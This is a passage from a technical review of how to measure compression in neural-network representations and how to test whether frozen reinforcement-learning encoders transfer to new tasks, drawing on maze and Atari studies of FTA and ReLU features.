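The experiments partly support the original bound. Galloway and colleagues tested it on networks of infinite width, for which they could calculate tight upper and lower limits on the mutual information. They trained classifiers to separate pairs of classes from five image datasets, with at most 2,000 examples each, and expected the bound to hold for about 95% of the classifiers. Over the course of training, it held for 100% on handwritten digits and on clothing, 93.6% on satellite images, 59.3% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 44.5% on house numbers. It did better for accurate models, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier had a gap of 5.6 points against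 a bound of 7.6. The bound was weak at ranking models, with a rank correlation between bound and gap of 0.19 to 0.39 among models that fitted their training data perfectly.

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 larger networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, batch sizes and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Networks whose layers kept more bits on average tended to have larger gaps in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A combined measure, which adds the bits held in the weights and takes the best layer, had a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.21 for the layer average and 0.85 for the combined measure. This is decent evidence that fewer bits go with smaller gaps in image classifiers, but how strong it looks depends on how one summarises the layers.

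### Why the bits are hard to measure

In an ordinary network, I(X;Z) barely depends on what the network has learned. With a strictly increasing activation such as tanh, almost any setting of the weights gives different inputs different features, even if the features differ only in the tenth decimal place. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information is infinite if the inputs vary continuously and equals H(X) if they come from a finite list. A tanh encoder in the maze would keep 7.43 bits both before and after training. ReLU is a partial exception because it maps all negative numbers to zero and so can merge inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that it can give finite mutual information even for continuous inputs.

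Researchers coarsen the features to get a measurement that changes. One method divides the range of each feature into bins and records only which bin the value falls in, so the result depends on the bin width. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed a well-known experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs, or 12 bits. As they shrank the bins, the curves converged on 12 bits at every stage of training, so the rise and fall in the original plots came from the coarse bins. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) distinguish between networks that compute with a few discrete levels and bins that the experimenter applies afterwards. In the first case, later layers receive only those levels, so the measured number of bits is a property of the network. In the second, later layers still receive the full-precision values.

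The other method adds noise to the features. Goldfeld and colleagues added it inside the network during both training and measurement, so the network had to work with it. In a digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 left the number of errors at about 50, while 0.5 raised it to 2,200. With the noise added, mutual information roughly equals the logarithm of the number of feature clusters that remain distinguishable.

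Adding noise brings back the scale dependence that made complexity reduction awkward. With noise of 0.1, the corridor's value encoder blurs neighbouring cells together and keeps at most 0.51 bits. An encoder that outputs ten times the value keeps practically all 2 bits under the same noise. Comparing two encoders this way requires either fixing the noise relative to the size of the features or reporting the size of each.

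Sample size is the remaining obstacle. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator can grow exponentially with the number of features. For one plot of a very small network, the theory required 4 billion samples for a tolerance of 10%. They used 4 million after checking that more samples made no difference.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, study networks whose units output only 0 or 1, so the mutual information between the input and the features is finite and equals the entropy of the features. They estimate it by counting how often each output pattern occurs. This works only if patterns repeat, because when every sample has its own pattern, the estimate is log₂ N for N samples, whatever the true value. By their rule, 800 samples are enough for about seven binary units and 10,000 for about ten. For eight units with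 8-bit precision, they calculate that about 10^35 samples are needed.

With the 1,000 sampled states that Wang and colleagues used for their scores, counting can give an estimate of at most 9.97 bits. That is enough for the maze, where counting would give roughly 7.3 bits against a true 7.43. It is too low for the Atari agents with their 3,136 features, because nearly every sampled screen would have its own feature vector and every encoder would get the same 9.97 bits. An estimate close to log₂ N is therefore a sign that the sample is too small.

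### Do networks compress as they train?

These measurement problems lie behind a long dispute. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks, mostly with tanh units, and tracked each layer's binned mutual information with the input and the label. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a long compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv's explanation is that once the training error levels off, random differences between batches push the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. This blurs irrelevant details of the input, which improves generalisation.

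Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that none of this holds in general. Networks with ReLU units did not compress, and there was no evident causal link between compression and generalisation. The compression phase also appeared when they trained on all the data at once, which removes the batch noise that was supposed to cause it. When the input contained a part irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did compress that part, but they did so during fitting, and their total information about the input could still rise.

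Shwartz-Ziv replies that using one bin range for all layers throughout training works poorly for ReLU networks, and cites later work that adapted the bins and found compression in some ReLU networks. That work also found that compression depends on the initial weights and increases with weight decay. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also lists positive results, including one for VGG16, a large image classifier.

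Goldfeld and colleagues gave the most convincing explanation of the curves. In their noisy networks, mutual information fell when inputs of the same class drew together into tight clusters, and binned estimates in ordinary networks followed the same clustering. They also trained the same small tanh network with a constraint on its weights that prevented clustering. The constrained network did not compress, and its test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, test loss started to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of the layers continued to compress. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links the fall in mutual information to the same kind of clustering, in which the features of each class contract towards a single point.

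Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks avoid the objections about infinite values, and they measured only layers that were small enough, with a few exceptions that they flag. Across 375 trained networks on four datasets, compression was common, with the final mutual information at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of the experiments. The rank correlation between the bits a layer kept and the accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86 across different groups of networks, so compression went with higher accuracy in some groups and lower accuracy in others. Their explanation is that a layer can lose bits either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to keep what the task needs, and the bit count doesn't distinguish between the two.

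Many networks cluster inputs that share a label, some of them late in training, but networks can generalise without doing so. The clustering can help or hurt transfer because it groups inputs by the labels of the source task. In an agent, that would mean grouping states with similar values in the source task, which is the start of specialisation.

The number of bits also doesn't show how hard the information is to use. Meng and colleagues' scrambled features kept every bit but were nearly useless to a new head. Ehrlich and colleagues partly address this with a score for how many units one must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. The score is 1 if single units suffice, and in their image classifiers it fell during training and from layer to layer. Calculating it exactly is feasible only for small layers, because the number of terms grows from 7,579 for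 five units to more than 7.8 million for six.

### Counting dimensions

Dimensions are much easier to count than bits. Put the features of N sampled states into a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the extent of the features along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for nearly the whole sum:

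effective rank = smallest k such that (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ often set to 0.01.

Suppose an encoder has eight features with singular values 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 20. The first three account for 90% of the sum, the first five for 97.5% and the first six for 99%, so the effective rank is 6 at a 99% threshold (δ = 0.01) and 3 at a 90% threshold (δ = 0.1). Some definitions use squared singular values, which gives 4 at the 99% threshold. Others use no threshold. The exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values gives 3.8, and the participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, gives 1.7. Two studies that report "effective rank" may therefore be using different measures.

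The oldest theory is for linear heads. A linear head on features of rank k can only produce value functions from a k-dimensional family. If it learns by least squares from n noisy values with noise variance s², its average squared error from the noise is s²k/n. Halving k therefore reduces this error as much as doubling the data, provided that the remaining directions can still express the value function. The error depends on the rank of the features, which can differ between encoders that keep the same number of bits. In the maze, one-hot features have rank 173 and row and column have rank 2, but both encoders keep 7.43 bits.

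Multiplying all features by ten leaves effective rank unchanged, which is an advantage over complexity reduction. But multiplying one feature by a thousand makes it dominate the sum and pushes the effective rank towards 1, although the encoder has lost no information. A large mean has a similar effect. ReLU features are never negative, so the first direction may mostly reflect their mean, and subtracting the mean can change the result considerably. The rank also can't exceed the number of samples, so it is at most 1,000 for Atari features measured on 1,000 states. Despite these problems, effective rank is useful for noticing features collapsing during training, and it takes little compute.

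Effective rank overstates the dimension of curved sets. Points on a circle spread in two directions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. Intrinsic dimension is this smaller number, the count of coordinates that one needs locally. A common estimator uses only the distances from each sampled point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. In high dimensions the two tend to be almost equal, and in low dimensions the second is often much larger. If the points are spread evenly at small scales, the estimate is

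d = N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

If the average logarithm is 0.5, the intrinsic dimension is 2.

This formula works poorly in the maze. A sample of 1,000 states from 173 cells contains many duplicates, for which r₁ is zero. Even with the duplicates removed, an encoder that outputs row and column puts most cells at distance 1 from at least two others. For those cells, r₂ / r₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which makes the estimate far too large. The formula is better suited to environments with continuous positions or velocities, though it still tends to underestimate the dimension when the true dimension is high and the sample is small.

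For a head that can fit any smooth function, the number of samples needed to learn the value function depends on both intrinsic dimension and complexity reduction. Suppose the features fill a region of width D in d dimensions, and the value function has Lipschitz constant L. To know the value everywhere to within ε, a learner needs samples about ε/L apart, or roughly (DL/ε)^d of them. With D = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 samples in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. Halving L, which makes the value function smoother, cuts the number by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 16 in four.

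Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, work directly with value functions. They bound the generalisation error of any state representation through its effective dimension, which measures how much knowing the value at one state helps predict the value at others. In experiments with classic representation-learning methods and on Atari games, they report that effective dimension explains well how the learned representations generalised.

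Leverage, a standard quantity from regression, illustrates the idea for a linear head. A state's leverage is the weight of its own measured value in its fitted value. With one-hot features it is 1, because no other state contributes to the fit. In the four-cell corridor, a constant feature gives every state a leverage of 0.25, because the fit is the average of all four values. The largest leverage times the number of states is 4 for the one-hot features and 1 for the constant. The constant feature needs the least data, but its fitted value of 0.86 is wrong by up to 0.14 however much data there is. Le Lan and colleagues describe this tension between generalising well and approximating well as natural.

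The value encoder fits the source task exactly, and its largest leverage times four is only 1.33, but it fits poorly when the goal moves to the other end of the corridor. The true values become 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, while the best fit from the old feature is 0.97, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.71. The leverage is the same on both tasks, so the problem shows up only in the fit.

### Counting states

If an encoder sorts states into groups and gives each group one feature vector, the simplest measure of compression is the number of groups, or abstract states. The link to generalisation is a proved version of the counting argument behind the input-compression bound. For a yes-or-no label, K groups chosen in advance, and m independent examples,

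(generalisation gap)² ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05 takes about 500 examples when the states are the nine cells of Lehnert and colleagues' grid, about 290 when they are the three columns, and about 220 when everything is merged into one state. Merging the three columns into one state saves only about 70 more examples and makes later tasks impossible. Researchers have also derived bounds on the number of abstract states for agents that learn by acting.

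This count includes the rare inputs that made the entropy argument fail. The input with 1.94 bits of entropy has 2^90 + 1 distinct values, so the count is a realistic warning in that case. But it can be too pessimistic, because it gives a state the agent visits once in a million steps the same weight as one it visits constantly.

Counting distinct states is easy only if the features are discrete. A network with continuous features gives nearly every input its own vector, so the experimenter has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as one state. The count then again depends on scale, and it can also depend on where the grouping starts. If the features are 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1.5, grouping everything within the threshold of 1 leaves 3 in a second group, while starting from 2 puts all three in one group. A count from a sample can also miss states that the agent rarely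 reaches.

A more serious weakness is that neither the count nor the mutual information shows which states the encoder merged. Merging the maze cells at (5, 7) and (6, 6), which is harmless only on the source task, reduces the count from 173 to 172 and the mutual information by about 0.012 bits, changes too small for any plausible threshold to flag.

### The measures side by side

The corridor encoders show how far the measures can diverge. The complexity reduction scores are again normalised by the value encoder and exclude pairs with identical features.

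| Encoder | Bits kept | Effective rank | Abstract states | Complexity reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.894 |
| Position | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.910 |
| Value | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ten times the value | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.900 |
| Two halves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.819 |

Only the last encoder discards any of the input, and its complexity reduction score is unremarkable. The next table compares what each measure requires and how it tends to fail.

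| Measure | What it needs | Depends on the task? | Depends on feature scale? | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information | Sampled states, a noise level or bin width, and many samples per feature | No, unless one counts only the superfluous bits | Not in theory, but yes with fixed noise or bins | Same value for every encoder, or an estimate stuck at log₂ N |
| Effective rank | Features of sampled states and a threshold | No | Not on overall scale, but on the relative scale of features | One large feature or a large mean hides the other directions |
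| Intrinsic dimension | Distances between the features of neighbouring states | No | Not on overall scale | Breaks down on duplicates and regular grids |
| Effective dimension, as largest leverage | Features of all states and a linear head | No; the fit to the values is a separate question | No | Best for a constant feature, which fits almost no task |
| Number of abstract states | Discrete features or a rule for merging close ones | No | Only through the merging rule | Does not show which states the encoder merged |
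| Complexity reduction | Features, values from a trained head, and other encoders for the normaliser | Yes, on the source task | Yes | Large features or nearly constant values score well |

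## Setting up a transfer test that isolates the features

A transfer test is needed to find out whether a set of features helps on a new task, since none of the measurements so far shows this. Such a test can easily mislead, because an agent can do well on the target task for reasons unrelated to its features. The maze study by Wang and colleagues is a good model, since nearly every step in it removes one of those reasons.

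### The procedure

1. Train an agent on the source task. In the maze, a DQN agent practises for 300,000 steps with the goal at row 9, column 9. An episode stops after 100 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.
2. Save the encoder as soon as the agent solves the task reliably, which here means 100 successful episodes in a row. Saving early is meant to limit overfitting to the source goal.
3. Freeze the encoder.
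4. Discard the old head and attach a new one with random weights.
5. Train the new head on the target task, here for 100,000 steps, with several step sizes, and keep the best one.
6. Give the baseline agents the same number of steps and the same tuning, and compare.

Wang and colleagues score an agent by recording its average return over the last 100 episodes every 10,000 steps and adding up these averages. An episode earns at most 1, so the total for a target task can't go much above 10. An agent that learns quickly gets a higher total than a slower one that ends up equally good. The total hardly reflects the length of the route, since a 90-step detour earns the same 1 as the shortest path.

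Step 5 needs a new search for the step size because training a small head on fixed features is a different problem from training a whole network. Wang and colleagues tried five values for each kind of agent on each target, ranging from 0.01 to 0.0001 for encoders with 32 features and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for those with 640. With 25,950 combinations of encoder and target, that makes 129,750 training runs, or about 13 billion steps before counting the baselines, so it makes sense to start with a small maze.

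Each step size was chosen using the same five runs that were reported, so every score is slightly optimistic. This barely affects the comparison as long as the baselines get the same advantage. But people reusing features in practice usually can't try five step sizes on every new task, so the results are closer to a best case.

The comparison also leaves out the 300,000 steps of source training that only the agent with the old features received. Leaving them out is fair for testing whether the features are reusable, but the result doesn't show that transfer saves training steps overall. If the features save 30,000 steps on each new goal, it takes ten goals to make up for the source training.

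### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What the agent does on the target task | Explanation it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scratch | Learns encoder and head together from random weights | The target is easy, and any agent would learn it this fast |
| Random | Keeps a random, untrained encoder frozen and learns only the head | The shape of the network does the work, or a head alone is simply quicker to train |
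| Input | Feeds the 675 raw numbers straight into the head | The task doesn't need an encoder, and a smaller network learns faster |

The agent trained from scratch is the most important baseline, because successful transfer is defined relative to it. In the maze, agents using random features or the raw input were not competitive, so the learned weights must contribute something. In the Atari tests, agents with a random encoder generally could not learn the target task at all.

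The 173 targets include the source goal, which is a useful check. If a frozen encoder doesn't help a new head learn the task the encoder was trained on, something is wrong with the set-up.

Meng and colleagues added two precautions in their image experiments. They compared 15 encoders with the same source accuracy, so differences in source skill could not explain differences in reuse. They also varied the amount of target data from 1 to 16 labelled examples per state, plus a condition with full coverage. An encoder can look excellent with 16 examples and poor with one, and testing only one amount would hide this.

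### Thirty kinds of agent

To find out which features transfer, an experimenter needs to compare different encoders. Wang and colleagues varied the auxiliary task and the activation that produces the features. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that the network learns through a separate head during the source phase. The errors in this prediction also adjust the encoder, and the experimenter discards the head before the target phase.

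| Auxiliary task | What the extra head learns |
| --- | --- |
| None | No extra head |
| Input reconstruction | To rebuild the image from the features |
| Next agent state | To predict how an action changes the features |
| Successor features | To predict the discounted sum of future features |
| Reward | To predict the next reward |
| Position | To predict the agent's row and column |
| One virtual goal | The values for a goal at the centre of the maze |
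| Five virtual goals | The values for goals at the centre and the four corners |
| Augmented temporal contrast (ATC) | To match the features of a randomly shifted image with those of the image three steps later |

An auxiliary task can also keep the agent from solving the source task if its loss affects the encoder too strongly. Miahi describes preventing this by starting with a loss weight of 1 and dividing it by ten until the agent solves the source task in all five runs.

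Combining the nine choices with three kinds of feature layer (32 ReLU units, 640 ReLU units, and FTA) gives 27 agents. Testing the FTA agent without an auxiliary task at four smoothing settings instead of one brings the total to 30. Five random seeds for each give the 150 encoders, and so the 25,950 combinations. Miahi's thesis adds a tenth choice, based on the graph Laplacian (a description of which states lead to which), for a total of 28,545 combinations.

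In *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, Pan, Banman and White (2019) designed FTA to give sparse features without an extra training objective. ReLU turns a number z into one number, while FTA turns it into a row of numbers, one per bin. If four bins cover the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, z = 0.3 falls in the second bin, so plain binning outputs (0, 1, 0, 0).

Plain binning has two problems. A small change in z usually changes nothing in the output, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn through it. It also gives 0.26 and 0.49 the same output. FTA fixes both by letting nearby bins switch on partially. If dᵢ is the distance from z to the nearest edge of bin i, or 0 when z lies inside it, the output of bin i is

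hᵢ = 1 − dᵢ if dᵢ < η, and 0 otherwise

where η controls how far the activation spreads. With η = 0.25, the distances for z = 0.3 are 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0.45, so the output is (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0). At z = 0.35 it becomes (0.9, 1, 0.85, 0). The output now moves with z, which gives the network a gradient to follow.

The maze agents with auxiliary tasks use 20 bins, each 0.2 wide, between −2 and 2, with η = 0.2. Normally at most three bins per number are active, so at least 85% of the 640 features are zero, whatever the network learns. However, the designer has to choose the range, and if z goes beyond 2.2, all its bins switch off and the gradient disappears.

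FTA needs no more learned weights in the encoder than the 32-unit ReLU layer, because the binning comes after those weights. But the head receives 640 inputs instead of 32, so its first layer has 40,960 connections instead of 2,048. FTA might do better just because its head is larger. Comparing it with the 640-unit ReLU layer tests this explanation.

FTA can also improve learning when nothing transfers. Pan and colleagues trained networks on a stream of inputs whose distribution drifted over time. They rated difficulty from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that successive inputs were more alike. ReLU networks got worse above about 0.5, while FTA networks got only slightly worse, and only above 0.9. They attribute this to sparsity, which limits how much each update interferes with what the network has already learned. An FTA encoder therefore needs an FTA agent trained from scratch as its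 baseline. Otherwise, gains from the activation could be mistaken for gains from transfer.

### Ranking the targets by similarity

Transfer to a goal next to the source goal is a much easier test than transfer to one across the maze, but the walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to difficulty. Wang and colleagues instead compare goals using the successor representation. For each goal, they join the lists for all 173 cells into one list of 29,929 numbers, and they measure the similarity of two goals by the dot product of their joined lists.

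In a three-cell corridor with the source goal at the right end and a discount of 0.9, the source goal scores 5.28 with itself, a goal in the middle cell scores 3.81, and a goal at the left end scores 3. The agent takes some of the same steps to reach the middle goal as it does to reach the source goal, but it moves in the opposite direction to reach the left end.

The ranking doesn't depend on any network, so it can't favour one kind of feature, but it requires a complete map of a small environment. For Atari, Wang and colleagues ordered the target game modes by how well an agent learned them from scratch, which reflects their difficulty more than their similarity.

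### What carried over

Many ReLU encoders did very well on the dozens of goals most similar to the source but fell below the scratch baseline on less similar ones, in some cases almost to the level of the raw-input agent. FTA encoders did about as well on distant goals as on near ones, and almost all of them beat their scratch baseline. The 640-unit ReLU encoders followed the same pattern as the small ones, and their totals fell between those of the small ReLU and FTA encoders. A larger head may explain part of FTA's advantage, but it doesn't explain why FTA features transferred well to distant goals.

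Miahi gives the averages over all 173 goals as ratios to scratch, where a value above 1 means successful transfer:

| Head | Features | Total for scratch | Frozen, no auxiliary task | Frozen, best auxiliary task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear | ReLU | 7.63 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Nonlinear | FTA | 8.49 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Linear | ReLU | 8.29 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Linear | FTA | 5.92 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

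Each ratio divides an encoder's total by that of a scratch agent of the same kind, which makes the nonlinear rows hard to interpret. FTA's scratch agent scores 8.49 out of about 10, so no FTA encoder could reach a ratio much above 1.18. Multiplying each ratio by its scratch agent's score gives totals of about 9.6 for the best ReLU encoder and 9.3 for the best FTA encoder. FTA's advantage is that it transfers well without an auxiliary task, with a total of about 8.8 compared with 6.7 for ReLU.

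The best ReLU result came from an encoder trained with the auxiliary task that had five virtual goals. This encoder had learned values for goals in every part of the maze before transfer to the target goals, so its success may be due as much to varied source training as to ReLU. The same auxiliary task made FTA features worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no auxiliary task helped ReLU features transfer to less similar goals, but Miahi's thesis lists two that did, the five virtual goals and ATC. Most of ATC's benefit seems to come from its random image shifts. Without them, its ReLU features did much worse, and an ordinary ReLU agent with the shifts alone did about as well as one with ATC.

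Other effects depended on the activation in ways nobody has explained well. Predicting successor features produced some of the best FTA encoders and some of the worst small ReLU encoders. In Miahi's results, the 640-unit ReLU encoder trained with this task did about as well as an agent with no auxiliary task.

The reported error bars are probably too narrow. Each bar summarises 865 results from only five encoders, each tested on 173 goals, and an encoder that does badly on one goal may do badly on many others. If all the variation came from the encoders, the bars should be about 13 times as wide (the square root of 173). Large differences, such as 0.88 against 1.26, are more trustworthy than small ones, such as 1.04 against 1.09.

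The frozen approach also worked outside the maze. A Rainbow agent trained on the default mode of Freeway, Space Invaders or Breakout generally learned other modes of the same game faster than an agent starting from scratch. In Freeway, this held even for modes with heavier, faster traffic and trucks that the source mode lacked.

### Linear and nonlinear heads

A linear head computes each action value as a weighted sum of the features. It takes little compute to train and is easy to analyse, and much of the theory in the previous section assumes it. It transferred badly in the maze, where frozen ReLU features with a linear head reached 42% of the scratch total, and 71% with the best auxiliary task.

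The scratch agent with a linear head scored 8.29, more than its nonlinear counterpart, so a linear head is strong enough for the maze. The problem probably arises in the source phase, where an encoder under a linear head only has to produce features whose weighted sums give the action values for one goal. Another goal needs different functions of position, and if no weighted sum of the old features produces them, a linear head can't represent the new action values. A head with hidden layers can first recombine the features nonlinearly.

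Wang and colleagues and Miahi's thesis disagree about whether frozen FTA features transfer to a linear head. Wang and colleagues state that no frozen encoder, ReLU or FTA, beat training from scratch under a linear head. Miahi limits that claim to ReLU and reports a ratio of 1.19 for FTA with successor features, though the thesis's concluding chapter repeats the broader claim. Different baselines could explain the disagreement. The FTA scratch agent's total was 5.92, so a ratio of 1.19 gives about 7.0, which is below the ReLU scratch agent's 8.29. The exploration schedules also differ. Wang and colleagues say linear agents explored more at the start of the source phase, while Miahi says they did so in the target phase, where the extra exploration would have lasted all 100,000 steps. FTA features probably do transfer to linear heads to some extent, but the evidence is thin.

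Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025), in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, tried to make features suit a linear head. They noticed that DQN often gives different states nearly parallel feature vectors, which leaves a linear head little to distinguish them by. Their method, DS-DQN, adds a penalty to the source training:

total loss = DQN loss + λ · average correlation between the feature vectors of two different states

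The weight λ starts at 0 and grows during training. After training, a new linear layer replaces the last layer and is trained on the frozen features. In Space Invaders, the average correlation between states at the end of training was 0.08 with the penalty and 0.95 without it.

They measure transfer by the number of episodes a linear learner needs to reach a preset performance level, so lower is better. They trained five encoders per method and averaged ten linear runs on each. The medians here come from their five published results per task. The last three tasks are simplified Atari games from the MinAtar suite.

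| Task | DQN features, mean | DS-DQN features, mean | DQN features, median | DS-DQN features, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 4,602 | 2,372 | 3,161 | 2,164 |
| Mountain Car | 1,672 | 1,125 | 157 | 595 |
| Breakout | 2,440 | 2,067 | 2,417 | 2,203 |
| Space Invaders | 6,017 | 1,875 | 4,699 | 1,551 |
| Asterix | 29,950 | 4,879 | 30,000 | 3,936 |

The gains in Space Invaders and Asterix are large. In Asterix, the linear learner on plain DQN features almost always hit the 30,000-episode limit. In Breakout, the gap is small compared with the spread. In Mountain Car, the plain features were faster in the median trial but slower on average because two of the five trials went badly. A linear learner on the raw inputs never reached the required level on any of the five tasks, so the learned features clearly helped.

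These results don't contradict the maze study, because the targets were much closer to the source. In Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, Sathish and colleagues moved the goal by a small random amount. In the three MinAtar games, they counted each new random start of the same game as a new task. Such targets mostly test whether a linear head can relearn the source task, so the results are weak evidence about distant targets. They also didn't compare against a deep network learning the target from scratch, so we can't tell from their table whether transfer beat starting over. A linear head on the 173 maze goals, with and without the penalty, would be a better test.

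### Choosing the source tasks

Training on one source goal does little to make the encoder keep features that only other goals need. The five virtual goals worked with ReLU, which suggests training on several tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how far this helps. They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent collects objects and combines them in the right order to make a goal object. The experimenter can separately vary the numbers of wall layouts, object assignments, and recipe shapes (which combinations have to come before which).

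An agent trains on one set of tasks, then the set changes and training continues. The transfer gap is

Δ = success rate at the start of the new set − success rate at the end of the old set

An agent that drops from 0.9 to 0.2 at the change has a gap of −0.7, while a gap near 0 means the agent kept its performance. Raising any of the three kinds of diversity in the first set moved the gap closer to 0 for both PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and PQN, a value-based method related to DQN. In a separate task where the agent pushes objects around a plane, the gap shrank from about −0.95 with one source task to about −0.5 with 1,000.

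The benefit reversed over longer sequences. When agents trained on ten sets of tasks in turn, those with 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes per set kept improving, from a success rate of 0.69 at the end of the first set to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started every new set close to where they had left off but then barely improved, from 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth. Their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues infer that later training kept refining what all the tasks share but stopped fitting what was specific to each new set. Larger networks, a transformer, replaying old tasks and two other remedies did not remove the plateau, and the same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics-based control domain.

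This favours varied source tasks if the encoder will stay frozen afterwards, and moderately varied ones if the whole network will keep learning through many changes. But the evidence for frozen features is indirect, because Seth and colleagues neither froze the encoder nor replaced the head in their main experiments. Their closest test gave each set its own output head on a shared network. Success fell to about 0.1 at every change, then recovered to the level of the other methods.

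The transfer gap is the wrong measure for representation transfer. A new head starts untrained, so the gap is large at first however good the features are. Learning speed is the better measure. A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time both before and after the change has a gap of 0.

### Mistakes that make a test uninformative

Weak source agents are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues traced inconsistent early results to agents that had not learned the source task properly. Features from such an agent may fail to transfer because the agent learned too little, whatever kind of encoder it used. Their saving rule guards against this, but it only requires the agent to arrive before the 100-step cut-off, even by a long route. Reporting source performance for every encoder lets readers check how well each agent learned the source task.

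The conclusion of a transfer test can depend on which target task is chosen. A small ReLU encoder looks like a success if the new goal is next to the old one and like a failure if the new goal is in the far corner. Averaging over many targets hides this pattern, so it is better to plot performance against each target's similarity to the source task. If only a few targets are feasible, they should include a near one, a far one and the source task itself.

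An untuned baseline can make failed transfer look successful. The plain ReLU encoder's total of about 6.7 is clearly worse than the tuned scratch agent's 7.63, but if a bad step size had held the scratch agent to 6.0, the encoder's ratio would have been 1.12. Using a baseline from another architecture can also inflate the result. The plain FTA encoder beats its own scratch agent by 4% but would beat the ReLU scratch agent by 16%, and most of that 16% has nothing to do with transfer.

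The last mistake is to mix frozen transfer with fine-tuning, in which the encoder keeps learning during the target phase. Keeping the old head causes a similar confusion, and the maze test avoids both. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of robot policies, separates the encoder's contribution from the head's by combining a frozen encoder with either the old actor (the part that chooses actions) or a fresh one. On two tasks, the frozen encoder with a fresh actor roughly halved the error in the value estimates, almost as large a reduction as transferring the whole network gave. On one of these tasks, the initial success rate was 58% with the fresh actor and 18% with the transferred one. Each arm had only one seed, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the results show that the old head can do harm.

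Whether frozen features or full fine-tuning works better can depend on the task. In *TD-JEPA* (2025), which pretrains encoders without rewards, frozen features sometimes beat full fine-tuning in a simulated maze for a four-legged robot but limited the agent's performance on a suite of standard control tasks. An experimenter who wants to know whether fine-tuning helps should run it as a separate arm, alongside the frozen encoder and the agent trained from scratch.

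## What the score predicted, and what happened when agents were trained to raise it

Wang and colleagues plotted each encoder's complexity reduction against its average performance on the 173 goals. A higher score went with better transfer among some sets of encoders but not others.

### Between activations and within them

All 60 FTA encoders scored higher than every ReLU encoder, and as a group they transferred better. Among the ReLU encoders, higher scores also went with better transfer, with a clear drop in performance at low scores. This pattern was reversed among the FTA encoders, where the three that transferred best had some of the lowest scores, diversity and sparsity in their group.

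The score can correlate positively with transfer across all encoders and negatively among the FTA encoders alone. Suppose three ReLU encoders score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and earn totals of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 on new goals, while three FTA encoders score 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999 and earn 9.3, 9.1 and 8.8. The correlation between score and transfer is then 0.99 across all six encoders but −0.99 across the three FTA encoders.

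The groups differ in more than the score. Switching from ReLU to FTA also gives the head 640 inputs, most of them zero, keeps every feature between 0 and 1, and limits how much one update disturbs another. Any of these changes could improve transfer and also raise the score, without the higher score causing the improvement. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that FTA transfers well mainly because of its high complexity reduction and diversity, but the data fit both explanations equally well.

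Encoders within a group share the same activation and differ only in their auxiliary task, their random seed and, for some FTA agents, the smoothing. Comparing them is closer to the usual decision of picking one of several encoders with the same architecture. The score would have helped someone choosing among ReLU encoders and misled someone choosing among FTA encoders.

Even among ReLU encoders, the score predicts transfer only loosely, since encoders with nearly equal scores could transfer very differently. ReLU encoders had lower scores than FTA encoders but did better on the goals most similar to the source. The small ReLU agent trained with five virtual goals had the highest average total, yet its score was lower than that of every FTA agent.

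The study varied the target in 173 ways but trained all 150 encoders to reach the same source goal. A different source goal might change the ranking of the encoders, but nobody has tested this.

When the properties are measured matters less. Wang and colleagues kept training the encoders past the point where they had saved them, and the properties mostly stayed the same, though complexity reduction slowly fell for a few encoders.

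### The turning point at 0.03

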